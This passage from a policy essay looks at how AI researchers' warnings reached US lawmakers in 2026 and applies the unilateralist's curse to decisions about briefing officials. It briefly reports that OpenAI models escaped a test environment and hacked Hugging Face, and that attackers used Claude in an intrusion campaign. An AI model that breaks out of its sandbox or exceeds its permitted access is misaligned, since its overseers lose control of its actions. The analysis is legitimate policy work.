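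Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic's report left out indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, asked in Ars Technica why attackers could get so much useful work out of models that often refused requests from everyone else or gave them misleading answers. Anthropic did not name the targets, and outsiders could not check the 80 to 90% figure without its logs.

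A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but it meant thousands in total, often several per second. An official who had repeated the first version to a minister would have greatly exaggerated the speed through no fault of her own.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. METR examined the attack and published its own account. The attack made the general claim easier to believe because it showed that AI agents could carry out a serious intrusion, but it did not confirm who was behind the 2025 campaign or how much of the work Claude had done.

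### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he insisted this was not a marketing stunt and gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Giving up the shares makes it harder to accuse him of promoting the company for profit.

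Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence safe. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes his follow-up, in which he called the risk from present models low and said he feared future systems that improve themselves. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying there was "no risk of extinction" from current models.

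Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* soon reported that Hubinger believed the chance was "under 10%", although he had given 10% as the lower limit.

Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement rather than a research finding, and nobody else can repeat the steps that led to it. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed. A survey could check that, but not whether they were right. Anthropic's risk assessment of August 2026 is easier to examine. It found a low risk that the company's models would exploit a powerful organisation's systems because the models' aims had diverged from their developers', although Anthropic was less confident of its conclusions than before. A legislator can ask which tests support that finding and compare it with the next assessment.

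Personal estimates can be useful to officials. Hubinger works on the problem he was describing, and his admission that his employer had no plan for it is worth investigating even for someone who thinks 10% is far too high. But officials need to know that the number is one person's judgement, and what evidence would make him change it. They can't simply average such numbers, because the estimates may refer to different outcomes and periods. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei has given a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That could cover many outcomes short of extinction, and the quotation gives no date.

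### How Congress and the president responded

The posts alarmed many legislators. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, in The Straits Times, says Reuters found a broader reaction than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, including comments from members who rarely took a forceful position on AI. Most were Democrats, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress. A group of House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until the House passed safeguards.

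On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they made their models more capable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency session, saying it would lose "the race to China". On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

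David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, used the executives' warning to argue against regulation. He told the companies to go ahead and be responsible but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules only days earlier. Sacks was right that a company can slow down without a law, but one that does so alone may fall behind its rivals, which is one reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

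In remarks quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson later explained Trump's use of the word "hoax" to reporters. "We've all seen this movie before," he said, describing a cycle in which people invent a catastrophe, the media gets excited, and everyone hears that they will be dead in ten years. Johnson was dismissing a warning because it resembled earlier ones.

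It is less clear that earlier warnings caused the refusal. Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, long before Coxon's post, and both he and Johnson had a separate reason to refuse because they feared falling behind China. Better evidence comes from a senior Democrat on a House committee, whose party leaders were calling for action. This legislator told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their credibility. The legislator still supported a special committee on AI, so doubts about Coxon did not lead to opposing all oversight.

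Reports of actual incidents concerned some members of both parties. On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to the House leaders to ask for laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. In the letter, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they cited recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "warning shots" and noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Officials could investigate such an event whatever they thought of the chance of extinction. The incidents and Coxon's warning came too close together to tell which influenced the signatories more. Johnson cancelled the last day of votes that week, and the House left a day early to campaign for the midterm elections.

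### Complaints about the messengers

By October, members of both parties were complaining about AI executives, but for different reasons. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), Senator John Curtis, a Republican, says the industry is out of touch and bad at selling its benefits. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objects that executives such as Altman want the world to accept some harm in return for those benefits. Only Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, attacks the warnings themselves, in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Khanna's distrust might lead him to support stricter rules and Moreno's to oppose them, so it would be a mistake to count both as evidence that warnings have backfired.

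Anthropic also gave its critics more to criticise. Officials were angry that it had waited to tell them about safety incidents involving government websites. It then proposed an AI safety bill that would override state laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, Anthropic's head of public affairs withdrew parts of the proposal. The threshold was less unusual than it sounded, since similar definitions already existed in California's law and elsewhere. But a legislator who already suspected Anthropic of using its warnings to obtain favourable rules would have become more suspicious.

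The companies' opponents could also benefit from the alarm. Murphy, the senator who had reacted strongly to the espionage report, told Curi that Democrats should make an issue of the industry's political money and data centres and "go on offense" to protect workers and children. Those are legitimate concerns, but none of them follows from Hubinger's estimate. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a researcher who briefs a Republican may have to spend much of the meeting showing that she isn't campaigning for the Democrats.

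### What followed by December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The wording combined two subjects, so a voter worried about her electricity bill counted the same as one worried about extinction. Politicians can cite polls and votes selectively, just as they can research. Local votes on data centres, for example, were mainly about electricity costs, noise and strain on infrastructure, and Landes warns in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* against treating them as support for a ban on superintelligence.

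The table lists some of the main federal proposals. The first three deal with the safety of advanced models.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists; ban superintelligence | In committee |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Give AI companies a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | Bipartisan talks had stalled in September |
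| FRONTIER Act, as a Democratic co-author was revising it | Expand incident reporting; require audits and disclosure when AI helps build new models | Its Republican co-author had not accepted the changes |
| Three chip-export bills | Restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Leaders had agreed to add them to the annual defence bill |
| Data-centre bill | Change permit rules; protect other customers from data centres' energy costs | The Senate had voted 73 to 25 to advance it |

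The chip and data-centre bills had come closest to passing, and neither depended on the September warnings. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the export bills had been in preparation for months. They also gained support from a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

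AP found no clear consensus on even the core ideas of the safety bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate draft would have overridden state laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump had softened his position since calling the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, but he had not accepted a law.

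Defenders argue that the warnings widened support for oversight, and there is some evidence for this. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year before, and credited public interest and pressure from new state laws. A September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", though a single poll can't show whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

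Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of such messages more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms. That supports the case for speaking openly about extreme risks. But the participants were not officials, and the experiments did not test the effect of years of warnings about a disaster that hasn't come.

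Some legislative interest also came before Coxon's post. Six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was already working on a bill about catastrophic risks. The September warnings probably brought more legislators into a debate that had already begun. The evidence that they hardened opposition is weaker, because the most prominent opponents had already taken their positions.

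### Whether false alarms reduce trust

Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on false alarms, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn whether a tornado came. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. They did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so unmeasured differences between areas could explain part of the result.

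JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The actual false alarm rate in their county predicted neither their impression of the rate nor whether they said they would take shelter. People may act differently in a storm than they say they would in a survey, so the study doesn't refute Simmons and Sutter, but it suggests that people can tolerate many false alarms.

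*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. People who received more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, though a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions.

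These results may not apply to officials who are warned about AI. A tornado warning is plainly wrong if no tornado comes, but people can disagree for years about whether an AI warning was false. A successful warning may even look like a false alarm. If Anthropic tells an agency about a software flaw and the agency fixes it before anyone exploits it, a sceptic can say there was never any danger.

Low probabilities make it even harder to judge someone's record. Suppose a researcher gives five unrelated warnings, each of which correctly puts the chance of an event at 10%. The chance that none of the five events happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so officials would probably see five apparent false alarms from someone who had made no mistake. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that stating the probability from the start would help, as long as the researcher has some basis for the number. If a warning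 of extinction came true, nobody would be left to learn that it was right. Officials can judge such a warning only by earlier signs, such as whether AI systems begin to improve themselves as quickly as the researcher expected.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the world was heading towards some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027. If that hasn't happened by then, his claim about what could happen may still have been reasonable, but an official who remembers it as a prediction will probably count it against the next researcher who asks for a meeting.

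## Why one person's judgement is not enough

A researcher who understands these dangers can still misjudge whether a particular briefing would do more good than harm. Her mistake is more likely to matter when other people have the same finding. Suppose five research groups have seen the same alarming test result, and any of them can email a minister. Four conclude that officials would overreact and that the news should wait. The fifth disagrees and sends the email, so the minister finds out despite the other four's caution.

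When several people could each disclose a finding to officials, the person who most overestimates the value of disclosure decides for everyone. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

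### How often someone speaks when nobody should

In the model, several people each want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can act. The act has the same value whoever does it. Each person estimates that value with a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is unrelated to anyone else's error. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

Suppose that disclosing a finding would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that each of five people errs with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A person discloses wrongly if she overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is that probability and n is the number of people, the chance that at least one of them discloses is:

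P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five people this comes to 58%. With ten people it is 82%, and it approaches certainty as more people learn of the finding.

The same problem affects timing. Suppose all five groups agree that the minister should hear the news eventually, and each estimates the best date with a standard deviation of three weeks. If every group acts on its own estimate, the group with the earliest date will tell the minister first, on average about three and a half weeks too soon.

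It is easy to badly misjudge whether a discovery will do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that a discovery that looks harmless can help an attacker, while one that looks dangerous can do good by warning people of a threat, and that there is no clear line between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues give two examples from nuclear physics. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and each kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. In the other example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off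 the British bomb project. Rotblat's case is closer to a briefing, because a government acted on what he revealed. But Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either disclosure was a mistake.

### Why like-minded advisers add little

If the five people average their estimates before anyone acts, and all abide by the result, most of their errors cancel out. The average has a standard deviation of 0.45, so it comes out above zero only 1.3% of the time. This cuts the chance of a harmful disclosure from 58% to 1.3%, even though no one's judgement has improved.

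This assumes that their errors are independent. People who work in the same laboratory, read the same forecasts and trust the same test tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the average (its standard deviation squared) is:

variance = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance for five people is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the chance of a harmful disclosure is about 10%. A sixth person of the same kind would reduce it only to 9.5%, while a sixth whose errors were independent of the others' would reduce it to 6.7%. Even an unlimited number of like-minded advisers would be wrong about 8% of the time, no better than two independent ones. (Like-minded people are also less likely to break ranks. At the same correlation, the chance that at least one of five acts alone is about 41%.)

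A mistake that everyone shares doesn't average out. If a faulty test leads all five to overrate disclosure by an extra 1, their average is as likely to be above zero as below it. For example, the two physicists Szilárd consulted shared his fear of a German bomb. A team that wants to tell a minister how well an AI model can hack may therefore learn more from one engineer who runs a power grid than from three more people who test models.

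### When anyone can veto

Requiring everyone to agree before anyone briefs officials creates the opposite problem, because one person's mistaken objection can block a useful disclosure. Suppose a disclosure has a true value of +1 and any of five people can block it. Each will underestimate it badly enough to object 16% of the time, so at least one will object 58% of the time. The UN Security Council works like this, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

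The table applies the same assumptions to six arrangements. Errors are independent except in the last row.

| Rule for five people | Harmful disclosure (−1) goes ahead | Useful disclosure (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may disclose | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The average estimate decides | 1.3% | 1.3% |
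| The average decides, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

A veto makes sense if wrongly disclosing something would do far more damage than wrongly withholding it, as might be true of working attack code, but much less sense for a warning about a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. A veto also works less well as researchers consult more people, because each one might object. If everyone Orpheus consulted before meeting congressional staffers had held a veto, the one person who objected would have stopped the meetings.

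*A rationale for unanimity in committees* notes that earlier studies found unanimity to be a poor way to combine what committee members know. It identifies an exception, which it tests in a laboratory, for cases in which members face personal consequences for how they vote. Suppose an employee's vote to report a dangerous model would anger her manager. Under majority rule, each member can hope that the others will provide the necessary votes. Unanimity makes everyone equally responsible for the decision, so nobody can leave the unpopular vote to someone else.

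The voting rule matters more when people are short of time. Groups that can talk freely reach the same decision under any rule, as the economist Krista Saral notes, but if talking takes much time or effort, they stop once they have as much agreement as the rule requires. A committee of five that decides by majority and wants to brief a minister this week might therefore stop talking once three members agree, and never hear what the other two know.

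### Ways to share the decision

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act or block alone hold back just enough to cancel the bias. They compare several ways of doing this.

The obvious way is to share data and reasons. A group that thinks a minister will overreact may know something about her that the others don't. But a team may not know who else has the finding, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also create the hazard that the group is trying to avoid, since every person who receives attack code can leak it. (The group can usually discuss what the minister is likely to do without passing the code around.)

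Someone who can't consult the others can set a higher bar for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which true values follow a bell curve around zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four, the bar rises to 1. Raising the bar from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four people discloses a finding worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also means that all four stay silent about a finding worth +1 about 6% of the time.

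Careful reasoning leads to much the same caution. In *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a scientist deciding whether to write a risky paper notices that her choice matters only if nobody else writes it. If the others have all seen the evidence and stayed silent, she has probably missed something. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever the evidence, and she can no longer learn anything from their silence. The solution is for each person who thinks the paper worthwhile to write it only some of the time. If there are 15 people, each is right 75% of the time, and wrongly writing the paper is as bad as wrongly holding back, each person who favours writing it should do so with a probability of about 15%.

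Few researchers would let a random number decide whether they call a minister, and even if they all did, the results would be poor. Under the post's formulas, at least one of the 15 would write a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their first impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so asking the others works much better than thinking hard about what they must believe.

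A vote also limits the influence of one extreme opinion, though the group first has to decide who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider restricting the vote to people who could act on their own, but this can skew the result. For example, a laboratory that thinks it unwise to test whether AI can design pathogens will have no results to disclose, so it would have no vote on whether another laboratory should disclose its own. People who will bear the consequences may deserve a say too. But someone who intends to brief the minister however the vote goes has a weak claim to vote, because she gives up nothing in return.

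Letting one person decide is quicker. Even picking someone arbitrarily, such as the tallest member of the group, removes the bias towards disclosure, because one person is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. But it doesn't protect against that person's mistakes, which is why the table shows 16% in both columns. It may still be the best choice when an attack is under way and there is no time for a vote.

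Groups can also defer to an existing institution or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. A group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons. Some AI research organisations, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI, have their own publication rules. But a national rule doesn't bind researchers abroad, so the rules of the most permissive country may still determine what gets published.

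If none of this is possible, a researcher can guess how the others would vote and follow the likely result. Her guess may be wrong, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it should still restrain her if she knows that she is one of the optimists. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". She can still believe and argue that the minister should know, without contacting the minister herself.

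*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organisations that want to protect AI systems whose welfare might matter. Each judges correctly 90% of the time whether to make the subject a national political issue now. If doing so would be premature, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does it anyway. The chance falls to 26% if outside critics and the organisations' own staff look for flaws in each plan and so reduce each organisation's error rate to 3%. It also falls to 26% if the error rate stays at 10% but the subject becomes a political issue only when two organisations push for it. A minister could protect herself similarly by waiting until a second group independently reaches the same conclusion.

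### When one person should speak anyway

A briefing differs from the model because telling an official something doesn't by itself change policy. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society already has many ways to catch individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to detect them. Similarly, a mistaken proposal for a new AI law has to get past officials, lawyers and a legislature, any of whom may notice the mistake.

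But Armstrong expects these protections to be weak for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. The curse is also worse when the official can act alone. Others have time to object when someone warns a legislative committee, but they may not if the warning goes to a minister with emergency powers.

A more basic objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, a former missile analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity would not clearly have done more good than harm in the past. But they suggest that people may remember the successes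 of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this concession should count for more. Loyalty, fear of punishment and ordinary conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. The post recommends instead that people who urge silence explain the specific harm they expect. This is sensible advice for peer consultation, because a researcher can check a claim like "the minister will probably ban the defensive tool as well" more easily than a feeling that the work is premature.

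A commenter on the post offers a better explanation of the Ellsberg case. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. An employee who discovers that her AI company has hidden a serious accident is in a similar position. Colleagues who own shares may have good arguments against telling the government, but their votes are biased estimates of the public interest. She still has reason to check her judgement with someone, preferably outside the company.

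### What the experiments show

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on whether people are prone to the unilateralist's curse. The 1,518 participants included elected policymakers and AI researchers, who took part in scenario studies. Participants often chose to impose a risky event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes made them hold back. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often, though less so when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high.

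In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated one of the games on a computer and fitted the simulation to the experimental data. A group opens box A unless any member insists on box B, and only one box contains a reward. Each player gets a private hint with a stated chance of being right. In a group of three, the simulated players insist on box B when they are about 76% confident that it holds the reward, which is close to the best threshold. In a group of 40, the best threshold rises to about 96%, but players still act at about 77%. Likewise, a researcher whose usual standard of evidence is careful enough when three teams have a result may be far too bold if she applies it when forty teams do.

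RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep group members from influencing one another too early. Each person privately writes down an opinion and the reasons for it, a moderator circulates an anonymous summary, and everyone may then revise their opinions. The group repeats this until it agrees or reaches a stopping point set in advance. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that the method has led to better decisions than unrestricted discussion on a variety of tasks. Anonymity makes it easier for junior members to disagree and for senior members to change their minds.

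A newer version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), asks each person for a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess. An organiser then combines the answers mathematically, so members don't have to agree. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate. That is close to judging whether a finding is right, which is one part of the decision to brief, but it is little help in predicting how a minister would respond. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) complain that natural resource managers still mostly gather expert opinion by informal and largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured ones work better.

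Ordinary discussion can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. People who learn what others think usually move towards the most common answers, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. If the group started out biased, its members' answers end up closer together but still far from the truth. Incentives can make this worse by pushing people to conform, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found. Researchers who depend on the same few employers and funders may have similar reasons to agree.

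Influence can make people's judgements more accurate. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they interacted. People can become more accurate by moving towards the group's average even if the average itself doesn't improve. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how much a few central members dominate the group and what people believed at the start. A famous researcher who opens a meeting by saying that the minister must be told could therefore do more damage in some groups than in others.

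Breaking a problem into parts may help too. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which 160 people made numerical estimates by dividing each problem into smaller ones. Those who worked in groups of four were more accurate than those who worked alone. A team considering a briefing could separately estimate how likely the finding is to be right, how officials would probably respond, and how much harm a month's delay would do.

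In *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, Avoyan and Onuchic tested disclosure itself, using groups that decided whether to reveal a result to an observer. The members wanted different things, whereas the curse arises among people who share a goal. When a group revealed nothing, observers were generally more suspicious of the members with more power over the decision. An official who learns that an AI company could veto a joint report may likewise take the report's absence as a sign of bad news about the company.

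No experiment appears to have tested whether experts make better decisions about briefing governments when they pool their judgements. The case for pooling rests on the model and on studies of other tasks, mostly ones with a known correct answer. There is no way to check what a minister would have done if she had heard the news a month later. Even so, asking five people to write down their estimates before they talk takes only a few minutes, and it prevents the first speaker's mistake from influencing the other estimates.

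## How to consult peers and decide whom to tell first

Five people who write down their estimates before they talk need to know exactly what they are judging, how long they have, and what will happen to their answers. Several AI research groups have published rules for deciding who may see risky work. These rules are a useful start, but they mostly concern publication and hardly mention briefings.

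### Rules that research groups have published

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adopted a policy in 2023 with three privacy levels. Anyone could see a public project, all employees and sometimes chosen outsiders could see a private one, and only selected people could see a secret one. Every new project began as secret, and anyone who wanted to open it up had to explain why. The director normally decided after talking to whoever had proposed the project. Apollo preferred to widen the audience in small steps because a publication is nearly impossible to take back.

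Apollo also promised to consult outside experts, such as those in governments, when experiments to bring out a model's dangerous abilities carried high stakes, to avoid acting unilaterally. This promise did not cover briefings. Apollo listed two downsides of publishing its work: bad actors might exploit the results, and new insights might speed up AI progress without improving safety as much. It did not mention that an official might misread a finding or respond to it badly.

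Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) keeps the strictest level as the default. It adds commitments to report findings accurately to governments, base policy proposals on strong evidence, and invite peer review. It does not require staff to consult peers before a briefing, and it omits the 2023 policy's promise about outside experts. Apollo still links to that policy as its "previous" one, so an outsider can't tell whether the promise holds.

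The gap matters more than it did in 2023 because Apollo now deals with officials more often. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office, due to open that June, to raise awareness of AI risks there and help develop policy. In September Apollo published a post about its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, decided what to publish more or less as a group. Staff announced when they intended to publish, and any of them could object. If they concluded after a discussion that the harm outweighed the benefits, they did not publish. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They still shared some unpublished work privately with selected people.

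An Epoch employee remembered three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, Epoch dropped a project or cut information from an article, for example to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The rule may therefore have worked mainly by making people think about objections before they finished a draft. The employee also thought that AI safety researchers had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling would hardly change how much big companies invested. Epoch described these rules when it was new, in about 2022, so they may have changed since.

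The AI company Conjecture has a narrower rule. Its *Information Hazard Policy* applies only to information that could directly help someone build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It explicitly excludes reputational and public-relations hazards. The policy probably wouldn't cover a briefing that frightened a minister into passing a bad law.

Tomasik consulted peers without following a formal rule. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) discusses how governments might race to build AI, and whether to publicise the idea at all. A friend had warned him that governments might start racing sooner if they took it seriously. He had two private conversations before he posted on the forum LessWrong, and the general view was that discussion there would do more good than harm. He thought the risk was small, partly because films had already made powerful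 AI familiar, and partly because governments that saw the danger decades ahead would have time to negotiate. But he thought the separate decision to inform governments widely should wait for careful agreement. Two conversations are a weak check, but he distinguished between telling colleagues and telling governments, which Apollo's and Conjecture's rules don't do.

### A procedure for briefings

A team could extend these practices to briefings and use findings from experiments on group judgement. The table separates what people already do from what is only inferred. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

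| Step | What people already do | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim and its limits on one page | Orpheus began to bring a one-page summary halfway through the 2023 congressional meetings | Giving the limits as much prominence as the claim |
| List the policies an official might adopt | Researchers have listed possible government responses to dangerous AI abilities | Adding harmful responses and estimating how likely each is |
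| Choose peers | Apollo promised to consult outsiders on risky experiments, and Epoch asked trusted partners | Including people who oppose the likely policy |
| Collect written answers before any discussion | Experts in other fields use the Delphi and IDEA methods | That this improves decisions about briefings |
| Revise, narrow, delay or proceed | Epoch edited articles and dropped projects | The time limit |
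| Record who decided and why | The founder of one advocacy group circulated his reasoning | Recording the advice that the team rejected |

Suppose a team discovers that a freely downloadable model can find security flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The model found usable flaws in 6 of 20 programs, while an engineer with ordinary tools and the same time found flaws in 2. The team wants to tell the minister responsible for water.

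The team puts both numbers on one page, followed by the limits: the model had the programs' source code, which an attacker might lack, and nobody tried the flaws on a working plant. Details of who ran the tests and how can go on an audit card. The team leaves the flaws themselves off the page. If its main concern is broader, such as future models attacking these systems without instructions, it should write that down too, as *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* recommends. Otherwise, a minister will probably fix only the pumps.

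Next, the team writes down how the official might respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI abilities that can serve both attackers and defenders, lists many possible responses. A government could test similar models, use the model to find and repair flaws, ask developers to protect their models better against theft, warn its allies, tighten export controls, or write a new law. The team should add harmful responses, such as a ban on downloadable models or a secret programme to attack other countries' waterworks. For each response, the team estimates how likely it is, how much good or harm it would probably do, and how easily the government could change its mind. A ban would do little to stop attackers who already have copies of the model, but would stop law-abiding water companies from using it to check their pumps.

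Five peers are probably enough, since having independent views matters more than having many. The team could ask someone who tests models at another organization and an engineer from a water company to look for technical mistakes. A former official could predict how the ministry would react. The team could get opposing views from a developer of open models, who would suffer from a ban, and from a security expert who thinks the public should already know about the findings.

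Orpheus prepared for the congressional meetings by role-playing them with policymakers and asking for blunt feedback. The team can do something similar by giving the former official two minutes to read the page, then asking her to write from memory what the team found and what she would do about it. If she writes that AI can cut off the water supply, the page needs more work.

Each peer then answers the same questions in writing:

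1. How is the finding most likely to be wrong, and how long would it take to check?
2. What would a busy official believe after reading the page once?
3. What would she probably do, and what is the worst thing she might plausibly do?
4. Who knows already, and when would officials find out if the team kept quiet?
5. What harm could happen during a delay of two weeks?
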